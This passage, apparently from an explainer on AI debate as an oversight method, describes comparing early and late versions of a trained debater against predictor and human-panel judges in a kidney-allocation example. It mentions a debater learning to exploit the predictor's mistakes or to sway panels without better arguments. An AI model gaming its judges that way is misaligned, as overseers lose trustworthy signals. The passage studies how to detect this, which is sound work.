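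Kenton and colleagues also matched debaters from different stages of training against each other, because steady win rates can hide changes on both sides. In the kidney case, a lab could have an early and a late version of Bob each argue for the man against the same Alice, with both the predictor and fresh panels judging the debates. If the late Bob does much better with the predictor but no better with the panels, he has learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes. If he does better with both, he may have found stronger arguments, or he may have learned what sways a panel.
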